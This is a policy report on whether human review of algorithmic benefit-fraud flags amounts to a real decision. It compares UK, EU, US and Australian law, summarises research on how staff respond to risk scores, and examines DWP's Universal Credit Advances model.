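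Hansard's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025) records ministers' objections to the Lords' version. Ministers feared it would stop DWP giving proper weight to a flag that was strong evidence of fraud. They did not want to legislate about an official's state of mind, and they thought that specifying who must review a case would undermine the principle that DWP's staff act for the Secretary of State. In the Commons, the minister added that it was unclear who would count as suitably senior.

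The last two objections are about wording. A bill could have required review by "an officer" without mentioning seniority. The objection about evidence is stronger against the ban on treating a flag as grounds for suspicion, but it gives no reason to oppose having a person look at the flag.

The replacement text does not require a suitably qualified human officer to review the information before DWP amends a benefit. Some politicians nonetheless described it as if it kept the Lords' safeguard, and the Conservative spokesperson in the Commons told MPs that such a review was required. Before the vote, Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE's *Joint Briefing on Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025) argued that a duty to consider more data does not ensure human involvement, because an algorithm can also combine several sources. The Social Security Act 1998 strengthens this point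 because it already lets a computer take decisions for the Secretary of State.

The duty to look at other information still gives claimants some protection. Suppose a bank flags a claimant with £18,000 in savings. If the claimant had told DWP that the money was a compensation payment that the rules ignore, DWP would have to take this into account. But if the money belonged to a relative and DWP's files did not show this, the duty would not help. Sullivan points out in *Benefits and banks*, a guide for welfare advisers, that the Act does not require DWP to make further enquiries. Claimants cannot appeal against a suspension, though they can go to court or ask DWP to restore the payments.

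In its *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (May 2026), DWP makes the fuller promise that staff will always decide whether to investigate and whether to change an award. A breach of the code does not by itself make DWP liable, although a court can take the code into account. DWP can also revise the code after a public consultation. The requirement for a human decision is therefore firm policy with some legal weight, but it is not a separate duty in the Act.

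Lord Vaux, who proposed Amendment 84, gave the Lords a recent example of what they wanted to prevent. He said the tax authority had used incomplete travel records to stop child benefit, affecting up to 23,500 people. He still accepted the government's version as getting "most of the way there".

### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court treats an existing entitlement to benefits as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the court held that New York could not stop welfare payments until it had offered the recipient a hearing. The state had to provide notice of the reasons, a chance to challenge the evidence in person, and an impartial decision-maker who had not made the original determination. The court was mainly concerned that eligible people might have nothing to live on while they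 waited for an appeal.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before a hearing. It set out three factors for judging how much procedure the Constitution requires:

1. the importance of what the person may lose
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it
3. the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard

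The court reasoned that the claimant's interest was weaker than in *Goldberg* because disability insurance was not based on financial need. It also considered written medical evidence easier to assess without a hearing than disputes that depended on whether somebody was telling the truth.

For a flagged overpayment, the loss is greatest if the agency will recover the money from a benefit the claimant lives on. It is usually smaller if the agency is pursuing a former claimant who now has a steady job, but a fraud penalty of several times the original benefit could make it large.

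The invented figures from the start of the report illustrate the other two factors. Reviewers who missed one in ten of the computer's mistakes would cut false debts from 850 to 85. Examining all 1,000 flagged claims at three hours each would take 3,000 hours, or about four hours for each false debt prevented, which looks like a strong case for review. If 95% of the flags were right, the same reviewers would prevent only 45 false debts, at about 67 hours each. Judges do not apply a formula like this, but the comparison shows why the Constitution might require more for a weak risk score than for a highly accurate match.

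Whether the law requires a hearing also depends on the type of question. In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), a case about Social Security overpayments, the Supreme Court interpreted the statute as requiring an oral hearing before recovery if the claimant asked the agency to waive the debt, because waiver depended on fault and fairness. The court did not require one if the claimant disputed only the existence or amount of the overpayment. It saw such disputes as mostly a matter of computation, and thought officials could usually correct errors on paper. That reasoning fits poorly when an agency calculates a debt from averaged wages, because the assumption behind the calculation can be false even if the arithmetic is correct.

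Federal law is more specific about computer matching. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 generally prevents agencies from cutting benefits because of a covered match until they have independently verified the information, told the person what they found and allowed time to contest it. In 2015, after problems with automated systems in several states, the Department of Labor issued similar guidance for unemployment insurance, under which states must check a match and give the claimant a chance to respond before deciding that there was an overpayment. These rules would have prevented much of the harm in Michigan, although they are mainly about evidence and only indirectly about human judgement.

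A memorandum issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, M-25-21, sets current federal policy on AI. It classes AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people, such as decisions about access to government services. Federal agencies had a year to introduce minimum protections for these systems, including testing, trained staff and human oversight. People affected should also have access to timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. Senior officials can waive the requirements. The memorandum does not require a person to decide each case in advance. It also binds federal agencies, whereas states run unemployment insurance.

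### Australia's unfinished reform

Australian social security law allows the head of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and it treats those decisions as the official's own. This power predates Robodebt, which was unlawful because the debts lacked evidence, not because a computer issued them.

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted this, at least in principle, in November 2023. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on possible rules from November 2024 to January 2025, but the government had not introduced a general bill by the end of 2025.

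A narrower reform, an amendment to the Privacy Act, takes effect on 10 December 2026. It will require organisations covered by the Act, including federal agencies, to explain in their privacy policies when computer programs make decisions that could significantly affect people, or do something substantially and directly related to making those decisions. It will not give claimants a right to a human decision.

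### A clerk who approves 200 debts a day

A process can involve a person and still count as automated in law. Under the test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, someone must be able to really influence the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In 2019 the ICO had already advised that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, not apply it routinely. The ICO also quotes a similar test from European data protection regulators for reviews after an automated decision. The reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and must assess the relevant data thoroughly.

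| Test | Authority | Information | Competence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO, before the decision | Can alter the result | Weighs up and interprets the recommendation | Required | No minimum |
| European regulators, after the decision | Can change the result | Assesses all the relevant data | Required | No minimum |
| AI Act oversight | Can disregard or reverse the output | Understands the output and the system's limits | Required, with training | No minimum |
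| UK rule on bank data | Not specified | Considers all relevant information DWP holds | Not specified | No minimum |

A clerk who approved 200 flagged debts in a working day of seven and a half hours, with no breaks, would have an average of 2 minutes and 15 seconds for each. If each case needed three hours of investigation, as in the earlier example, all 200 would take one person 80 working days.

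No test in the table sets a minimum review time, so the speed does not automatically make the approvals meaningless. But while two minutes is enough for the clerk to check that the name on the flag matches the name on the claim, it is too short to read a year of payslips or phone the claimant to ask whose money is in an account. Without time for those checks, even a clerk with full authority to reject a debt will rarely find grounds to do so.

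Even so, the figure of 200 could be misleading. If colleagues had already investigated the cases, heard from the claimants and worked out the amounts, they would have provided the meaningful involvement, and the clerk's approval could be a quick final check. The number of debts the clerk rejected would also be useful to know. A clerk who approved 200 simple cases and sent 100 others to an investigator would be using some judgement to sort them, although with even less time for each.

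If nobody else has examined the cases and the clerk sees only a summary and an "approve" button, the decisions to impose the debts are probably solely automated. In the EU, they would be unlawful unless legislation authorised them and provided suitable safeguards. In Britain, they could be lawful, but the agency would owe each claimant information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the debt. In the United States, a court would ask whether the agency had verified the match and given the claimant notice and a chance to respond, and the clerk's two minutes would be weak evidence that it had. In Australia, the debt's validity would depend on the evidence for it, regardless of who approved it.

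### Before the debt or on appeal

The rules differ most in when a person has to take part.

| Place | Must a person decide before the debt? | Can the claimant get a person afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, unless a law authorises automation (or another exception applies) | Yes, through appeal and any safeguards in that law |
| Britain, generally | No, though stricter conditions apply to sensitive data | Yes |
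| Britain, bank data | Yes under DWP's code, but the Act has no express rule for changes to benefits | Yes, but there is no appeal against a suspension |
| United States | No general rule, but agencies must verify many matches, and some claimants can demand a hearing first | Yes |
| Australia | No general rule | Yes, through internal review and a tribunal |

The main argument for waiting until appeal for a human decision is that it directs staff to the cases people dispute. If the agency has reliable payroll records and the claimant agrees with them, a reviewer may do little more than repeat a subtraction. The person who handles an appeal also has the claimant's side of the story, which an earlier reviewer may lack. And if an official must approve every debt, a clerk with 200 cases can end up approving them with little scrutiny, which makes the computer's decisions look like considered human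 ones.

But an appeal helps only people who make one. In the pilots for Robodebt, about 40% of claimants contacted the department. If the same share of people challenged the 850 false debts in the invented example, and every challenge succeeded, the other 510 people would still owe money they had been entitled to keep. People who have moved house, are ill or cannot follow the letter would be overrepresented among them, because they are less likely to reply.

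Who bears the cost of a mistake also depends on when a person checks the decision. If the check comes first, the agency waits for money it may be owed, whereas if it comes only on appeal, the claimant may lose income in the meantime, and a later refund will not undo missed rent. This was the reasoning in *Goldberg*, and it applies most strongly to suspensions and to deductions from a benefit that someone lives on. It is weaker where the agency takes no money until the time for a challenge has passed, or where the computer is correcting an underpayment in the claimant's favour.

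## Do staff catch the algorithm's mistakes?

The legal tests for a human decision assume that reviewers with enough authority, information, competence and time will notice when a flag is wrong. Researchers have studied how staff respond to algorithms in several public services, though rarely in benefits. They have mostly found that staff often overrule the algorithm, and are sometimes right to. But staff catch some kinds of mistake much better than others, and they make mistakes of their own. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, staff examined claims and still wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents.

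### Do people defer to a computer?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the best-known public-sector experiments on this question, three studies in the Netherlands published in 2023 as *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making*. Participants made decisions about teachers, using a prediction of performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people had automation bias, they should have followed the algorithm more readily than the expert, but they did not do so in the first experiment (605 participants) or the second (904).

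The participants may still have been poor at rejecting bad advice. The study compared trust in a computer with trust in an expert, so people who followed both too readily would show no automation bias. Similarly, a reviewer who trusts computers no more than human experts might still uphold too many false flags, because every file they review is already marked as suspicious.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits what one already believes about a person or group. The effect was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

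The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants also differ from the general public in training and experience, and the experiment could not separate these explanations.

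Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these could correct a faulty algorithm, but they could equally ignore a sound one that contradicted a prejudice. A benefits reviewer who already distrusts self-employed claimants might treat that distrust as evidence supporting the flag and not look for more.

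*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people follow incorrect AI advice, comparing 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion, than to follow incorrect advice.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) deals with a task closer to reviewing benefit debts. A default judgment is a court order against someone who has not responded to a claim, often for money. Reviewers caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but accepted some, and its good advice improved their accuracy more than its bad advice reduced it.

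Error rates may be higher than this when staff review overpayments. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants had the evidence against the prediction in front of them, whereas a benefits reviewer may have to phone an employer or a bank to find any.

### When the computer showed the wrong score

The best evidence from real work comes from a software error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on the child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each family from 1 to 20, partly on how likely the authorities were to remove a child from the home. If that risk scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it. But faulty database queries sometimes returned zeros in place of a family's history, so the tool displayed the wrong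 score.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculates the scores that staff should have seen and compares them with what staff did, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for its mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such families, so they clearly used the tool. But they did not follow it blindly. They investigated 66% of all families labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled by mistake.

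Staff did better when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those who should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After home visits, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range, which suggests that staff had chosen well.

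A false overpayment flag, however, is like a score that is too high, and staff were much worse at spotting those. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with accurate ones. Even at the top, they investigated only nine percentage points less often when the mandatory label was a mistake. These results do not measure how often staff made mistakes, since many of the scores were only slightly wrong and some families without a mandatory label still needed a visit. But they are less reassuring about false debts than the study's headline result.

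De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff could correct the tool. Staff had heard the call and could open the original records, which were right even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool did not explain its scores, which may have encouraged staff to look at the records themselves. The researchers could not test which reason mattered most. The Robodebt whistleblower, by contrast, described officers who could not check debts against the evidence on file.

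A later randomised trial, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), tested whether children fared better when social workers could consult a risk score. It followed 4,681 cases in an American county where teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. The teams could see the score for a random selection of families and were free to ignore it. They looked at it in at least 73% of those decisions.

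Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall and no more of those with high scores. The teams' discussion notes suggest that with the score, they did not have to search through a family's past and had more time for the current allegation and recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone, but this is less certain because legal and practical limits ruled out a group in which the algorithm made the decisions.

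Staff can also ignore a score without improving on it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. The caseworkers rarely changed a decision to match the score, partly because the tool lacked information about the family's circumstances. The researchers found no sign that they objected to algorithms on principle.

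The Allegheny study and the trial both suggest that reviewers are most useful when they have information the algorithm lacks. For example, a reviewer who sees only that a data match found £8,000 in a claimant's bank account has little basis for disagreeing with it, but asking the claimant may reveal that the money belongs to a relative.

### Trials with benefit and employment staff

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with the Colorado adjudicators who decide unemployment benefit claims. Adjudicators often have to ask the claimant and the former employer why a job ended. The researchers built a language model that suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions. In a randomised trial on real past cases, some adjudicators used the model and others worked unaided.

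The adjudicators liked the system, and the questions they produced with it were much better than those in the agency's historical files. But the adjudicators were no better or faster than colleagues who worked without it during the trial. Without that control group, the agency could have credited the AI with the whole improvement. The system may have made adjudicators more consistent with each other, which would matter to claimants whose result depends on which adjudicator gets the file. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions another trial, in which chatbots could help benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when their output was accurate.

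Staff may also change their behaviour in ways the agency did not intend. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each jobseeker would be out of work. The aim was to shift effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers believed the predictions and adjusted their effort, but not as intended.

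Staff in these trials drafted questions, looked up facts or divided their time between clients, so the trials did not measure how often reviewers would uphold false overpayment flags.

### Can people correct a biased algorithm?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight stops discrimination, as the EU's AI Act relies on it to do. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a paid task, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well or repaid more.

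One group decided without AI advice. Another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on its AI could lead to discrimination.

The professionals followed the fair and generic AIs at the same low rate. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The AI's bias still affected their choices. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, while those using the fair AI favoured neither sex and those using the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as strongly with an AI as without one.

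Staff who often disagree with an algorithm are not necessarily catching its mistakes. They can reject much of its advice, good and bad, and still make biased decisions because of the advice they accept. The Joint Research Centre concluded in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

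The payments probably affected the results, because the professionals would usually have earned more by following either AI, including the biased one. Real employers also give staff reasons to go along with bias. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A reviewer whose office reports its success in money saved has a similar reason to uphold a doubtful flag.

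### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and settled the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on past applications, to select claims for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) explains that an official manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so people without it were more likely to be checked. The official was not told why the model had given an application a high score, and so started the review without a specific discrepancy to investigate.

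The repayment rule then turned small faults into very large debts. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. The authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing.

If a year of childcare cost €10,000 and the allowance covered 90%, the parent received €9,000 and had to contribute €1,000. Under the authority's rule, a parent who could prove paying only €800 of that €1,000 had to repay all €9,000. A proportionate calculation would have allowed 90% of the €9,800 in proven costs, or €8,820, and the parent would have owed €180. A careful reviewer would have confirmed that €200 was missing and still demanded the full €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld this strict reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

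Officials also expected to find fraud. After criminal gangs were caught claiming Dutch allowances, politicians pressed the tax authority to be tougher. A special team began investigating whole childcare agencies and treated every parent who used a suspected agency as a suspect. In a 2014 investigation known as CAF 11, the authority stopped payments to about 300 families. Officials assumed that about 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong. Reviewers with that expectation would tend to see a missing receipt as proof of fraud, when the parent might simply have lost it.

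The authority also labelled many parents intentional or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. Some families lost their homes. In 2019 a government-appointed committee led by former minister Donner concluded that the authority had shown institutional bias in the CAF 11 case. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

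The risk model was only partly to blame for the scandal, because many of the families came to the authority's attention through the group investigations. The strict rule and the suspicion would still have ruined people without the model. In March 2017 Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in CAF 11 and should compensate the parents, but managers did not act on the memo. Like the Robodebt staff who warned of incorrect debts, Palmen noticed the mistake but did not have the power to correct it.

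### How many false debts get through?

The earlier example had 1,000 flagged claims, of which 850 were correct and 150 contained an overpayment. If reviewers confirm 90% of the overpaid claims but also wrongly confirm 30% of the correct ones, they raise 135 true debts and 255 false ones. Almost two-thirds of the people who receive a demand do not owe the money, even though someone has looked at every case. The table shows what happens if reviewers wrongly confirm fewer claims and still find 90% of the overpayments.

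| Share of correct claims wrongly confirmed | False debts | True debts | Share of debts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 255 | 135 | 65% |
| 10% | 85 | 135 | 39% |
| 5% | about 43 | 135 | 24% |
| 1% | about 9 | 135 | 6% |

If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the correct claims as overpayments instead of 30%, there are about 212 fewer false debts. A person reviews the claims in both cases, so the reviewers' error rate matters more than their presence. Finding more of the real overpayments would do little to lower the share of debts that are false. If reviewers found all 150 but still wrongly confirmed 30% of the correct claims, 63% of the debts would be false.

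If an agency wanted no more than one debt in 20 to be false, its reviewers could wrongly confirm overpayments on no more than seven of the 850 correct claims. That standard would be very hard to meet when records are incomplete and claimants may not reply. More accurate flags would make it easier. If 600 of the 1,000 flagged claims contained an overpayment, reviewers with the original 30% and 90% rates would raise 120 false debts and 540 true ones, so 18% of the debts would be false.

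The agency cannot judge its reviewers by how often they reject flags, although researchers sometimes use this measure. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), for example, uses the rate at which reviewers reject an algorithm's recommendations to decide whether oversight exists only in name. A low rate can reveal that reviewers approve almost everything, but a high rate doesn't show that their decisions are accurate. The reviewers who wrongly confirmed overpayments in 30% of the correct claims rejected 610 of the 1,000 flags and still issued more false debts than true ones. The agency would have to reinvestigate a sample of the confirmed debts to find its real error rate.

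An average can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose that 170 of the 850 correct claims come from a group that reviewers distrust. The reviewers wrongly confirm half of these, creating 85 false debts, and a quarter of the other 680, creating 170. The total is still 255 and the average still 30%, but the distrusted group has a fifth of the correct claims and receives a third of the false debts. Selective adherence could produce this pattern even if the algorithm flagged both groups with equal accuracy.

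*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI flags for payment errors in SNAP, the American food benefit. It assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. Those figures help estimate how much money an agency would save, but the number of false debts depends on how often reviewers "correct" a payment that was already right.

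### The penalties that Britain withdrew

The fraud penalties that DWP withdrew give some idea of how often trained staff get a serious decision wrong. These administrative penalties are half the overpayment, with a minimum of £350 and a maximum of £5,000, and the claimant must also repay the overpayment. DWP offers them when trained investigators believe there is enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, a higher standard than it needs for an ordinary debt.

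Civil Service World reports that, after a review, DWP rescinded 128 of the 567 issued in 2023–24 and 69 of the 272 issued in 2024–25, or 23% over the two years. The reasons included procedural errors, weak evidence and staff not fully considering the circumstances of a case.

The claimants' agreement to pay was a poor safeguard. People who refused an administrative penalty faced possible prosecution, so even someone with a good defence had a reason to accept.

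The 23% figure shows that trained people can make many mistakes under a demanding standard of proof. Similarly, Michigan later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had involved an investigator. The 23% does not measure how well staff check an algorithm, since Civil Service World does not say how the cases first came to investigators. It is also not a rate of false debts, because the claimants must still repay the overpayments. DWP has responded to the mistakes with new training and guidance and more independent senior decision-makers. Its fraud teams secured only 68 administrative penalties in 2025–26.

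### Does human oversight give bad algorithms cover?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green's first criticism is that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and may add their own biases. The second is that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools seem acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about a tool by pointing to the person with the final say, and can blame that person when something goes wrong, even though managers chose the tool and set the workload.

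The child-protection studies are evidence against a sweeping version of the first criticism. The Allegheny staff corrected many scores that were too low, and the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial improved children's lives without following the algorithm mechanically. Removing those people would probably have made the decisions worse. But they had information that the algorithm lacked and were free to disagree with it, so their success is only weak evidence that a clerk who approves 200 debts a day from a summary on a screen would catch the algorithm's mistakes.

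The second criticism is harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools an agency would have rejected if it had been unable to promise human review. One example of the kind of reassurance Green has in mind is the entry for Avola, a tool that supports caseworkers' decisions, in a public register of algorithms. The entry emphasises that Avola decides nothing automatically and that a caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may regard the tool as simply applying the law and so hesitate to contradict it. The paper analyses what could go wrong, and does not show that Avola's caseworkers have deferred to the tool.

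Supporters of human oversight argue that it creates accountability by giving the task to a named person. In *Better together*, Corrêa identifies this claim alongside the claim that oversight can reduce bias and error. The supporters' disagreement with Green depends largely on what that person can do. If reviewers can obtain payslips and cancel a debt, it is reasonable to hold them responsible for ignoring the evidence. In the Netherlands, an official who applied the all-or-nothing rule had no such choice, and blaming the official would have protected the people who wrote and defended the rule.

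In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) point out that letting staff change any recommendation also has a drawback, because the people who chose the algorithm no longer control what the system achieves. They also prove that an agency can choose the wrong algorithm if it fails to predict which recommendations staff will change, even when staff may change only a small share of them. For instance, a benefits agency might select a model because it flags two regions equally often, but more suspicious staff in one region might then confirm far more of the flags.

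Green would instead require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the evidence supports the proposed human oversight. The public could then review that case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. The successful overrides are consistent with this proposal, because a good system of review could meet its requirements. In the example of 1,000 flags, an agency whose staff wrongly confirmed 30% of the incorrect flags would have to defend 255 false debts before sending any demands.

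## How can human review be organised so that it is a real decision?

An agency that wants its staff to make real decisions has to settle what reviewers see, how long they can spend on a case, and whether they are free to reject a flag. The Universal Credit Advances model, which DWP uses to pick out suspicious requests for early payment, is a useful example because DWP has tried to stop staff from simply following it. But the model screens requests before DWP pays them, so reviewers don't decide whether a claimant owes money for past payments, and the example is more useful for organising reviews than for setting debts.

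### How a request reaches a member of staff

New claimants who cannot manage until their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance of up to the full estimated amount, which they later repay. DWP used to verify every claimant's circumstances at an appointment before paying an advance. According to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*, it introduced the model in 2022 so that staff could concentrate on the riskiest requests.

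DWP describes the process in the government's public register of algorithms, under the title *Universal Credit Advances Model*. When someone asks for an advance, the benefit system sends details of the claim to a model trained on the outcomes of past requests, which estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. The model immediately refers requests it rates as high risk to a member of staff, who looks at the available information and approves or declines them. If neither the model nor any other fraud control flags a request, DWP approves it automatically.

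A person who is refused can appeal or ask again. The refusal does not decide whether they are entitled to Universal Credit.

### What DWP hides from its reviewers

DWP leaves the risk rating out of the referral and does not tell the reviewer that the model made the referral. It also mixes in control cases, which are requests that the model rated as low risk.

A reviewer who doesn't see the score cannot treat a very high one as the answer, or demand more evidence before approving a claim scored at 90% than one scored at 60%. But the reviewer still sees the claim, so if the model flags a certain type of claimant too often and the reviewer distrusts the same type, the reviewer can still accept the flag for a bad reason. The reviewer also has no hint about what to check, like the Dutch officials who did not know why a childcare claim had scored highly.

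Hiding the source of a referral protects against automation bias, since reviewers cannot defer to a computer if they do not know one was involved. DWP can do this because its other fraud controls also send referrals to staff. Reviewers may still be suspicious of every referral, because they know it was flagged.

The control cases are meant to reduce that suspicion, and their effect depends on how many there are. Suppose that 15% of high-risk requests and 5% of low-risk requests are fraudulent. In a queue of 90 high-risk requests and ten controls, 14% would be fraudulent, so a reviewer would have almost as much reason for suspicion as without controls. In an even mix, 10% would be fraudulent. Adding controls makes more work for staff and delays more people whose requests the model rated low-risk, but it also shows DWP how much fraud the model misses.

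DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard". Requiring a human decision prevents the model from refusing anyone by itself, but it does not ensure that the reviewer has enough time or skill. In the register, DWP entered "N/A" under required training, though this may only mean staff need no training on a model they never see. DWP withheld the number of referrals, so outsiders cannot work out how many each reviewer handles.

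### How well the model finds fraud

In July 2025 DWP published *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering requests for advances from April 2024 to March 2025. It found the model 2.9 times as effective as a control sample at identifying fraudulent requests, meaning that staff refused high-risk requests 2.9 times as often as requests in the sample.

DWP says that sample combined random low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", which is unclear. If this meant equal numbers, the ratio could not be more than 2, because half the control sample would be the same kind of requests as the group it was compared with. DWP may have meant that it took the same fraction of each group, which would make the sample resemble requests as a whole.

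The ratio also does not show how many flags are right. DWP estimated that fraud and error cost between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances that year, or up to 7.5%. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, a model 2.9 times better than chance would be right about 22% of the time, and the others it referred would have done nothing wrong. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate measures money, not requests, and leaves out fraud that DWP stopped.

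The direct savings have been small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025), said that staff had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. That is at most about £700 a request and £1.7 million a year, before subtracting the cost of the model and the reviewers. Schofield credited DWP's controls as a whole with preventing much more. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 fraudulent advances over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. The model is one of several changes since then, and DWP has no programme of random checks to measure exactly how many requests are fraudulent.

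The main harm to honest claimants is delay. Requests that no control flagged had a median delay of zero days, compared with one day for requests that the model flagged and staff approved. Half of the people in the second group could have waited much longer than a day without changing the median, and even a few days matter to someone with no money. The one-day median also excludes anyone staff wrongly refused.

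### Two measures of fairness

DWP compares groups of claimants using two ratios. Its "risking disparity" is the share of one group's requests that the model rates as high risk, divided by the share for a comparison group. Outcome disparity does the same for the share of those high-risk requests that staff then refuse. A ratio of 1 means the groups are equal, and DWP calls a difference notable if the ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.25.

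The first two columns of figures in the table are DWP's. The last column is an illustration that assumes the model refers 1% of each comparison group and staff refuse 20% of those referrals. Each comparison group would then include 800 people per 100,000 whose requests staff approved after a check.

| Group (comparison group) | Referral ratio | Refusal ratio after referral | Checked but approved, per 100,000 (800 in comparison group) |
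|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 1,830 |
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1,270 |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | 850 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1,120 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2,480 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 790 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 330 |

The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but staff refused about the same proportion of referrals in each group. This suggests the flags were about equally accurate for both groups. The burden was still unequal, because honest non-UK nationals were much more likely than honest UK nationals to have to wait for a check.

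The figures for older claimants are worse. Compared with people aged 35 to 44, those aged 55 to 65 were nearly three times as likely to be referred, and their referrals were little more than half as likely to end in refusal. People over 65 were 49 times as likely to be referred, and their referrals were 23% as likely to end in refusal, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

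The table suggests that DWP's test of a good result is weak. The test is whether the two ratios are consistent, and DWP judged that couples passed because both of their ratios were below 1. Yet staff would check nearly as many honest couples as honest single people, and would find only a fifth as much fraud among the couples. The model's flags were much less accurate for couples, the same fault that DWP recognised for older claimants.

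DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination. Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that it could test, because too few of the high-risk claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis, released to the Public Law Project, had also found disparities.

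### When staff decisions become the answer key

The assessment counts a referral as correct if a member of staff refused the request, so a mistaken refusal still counts as fraud found by the model.

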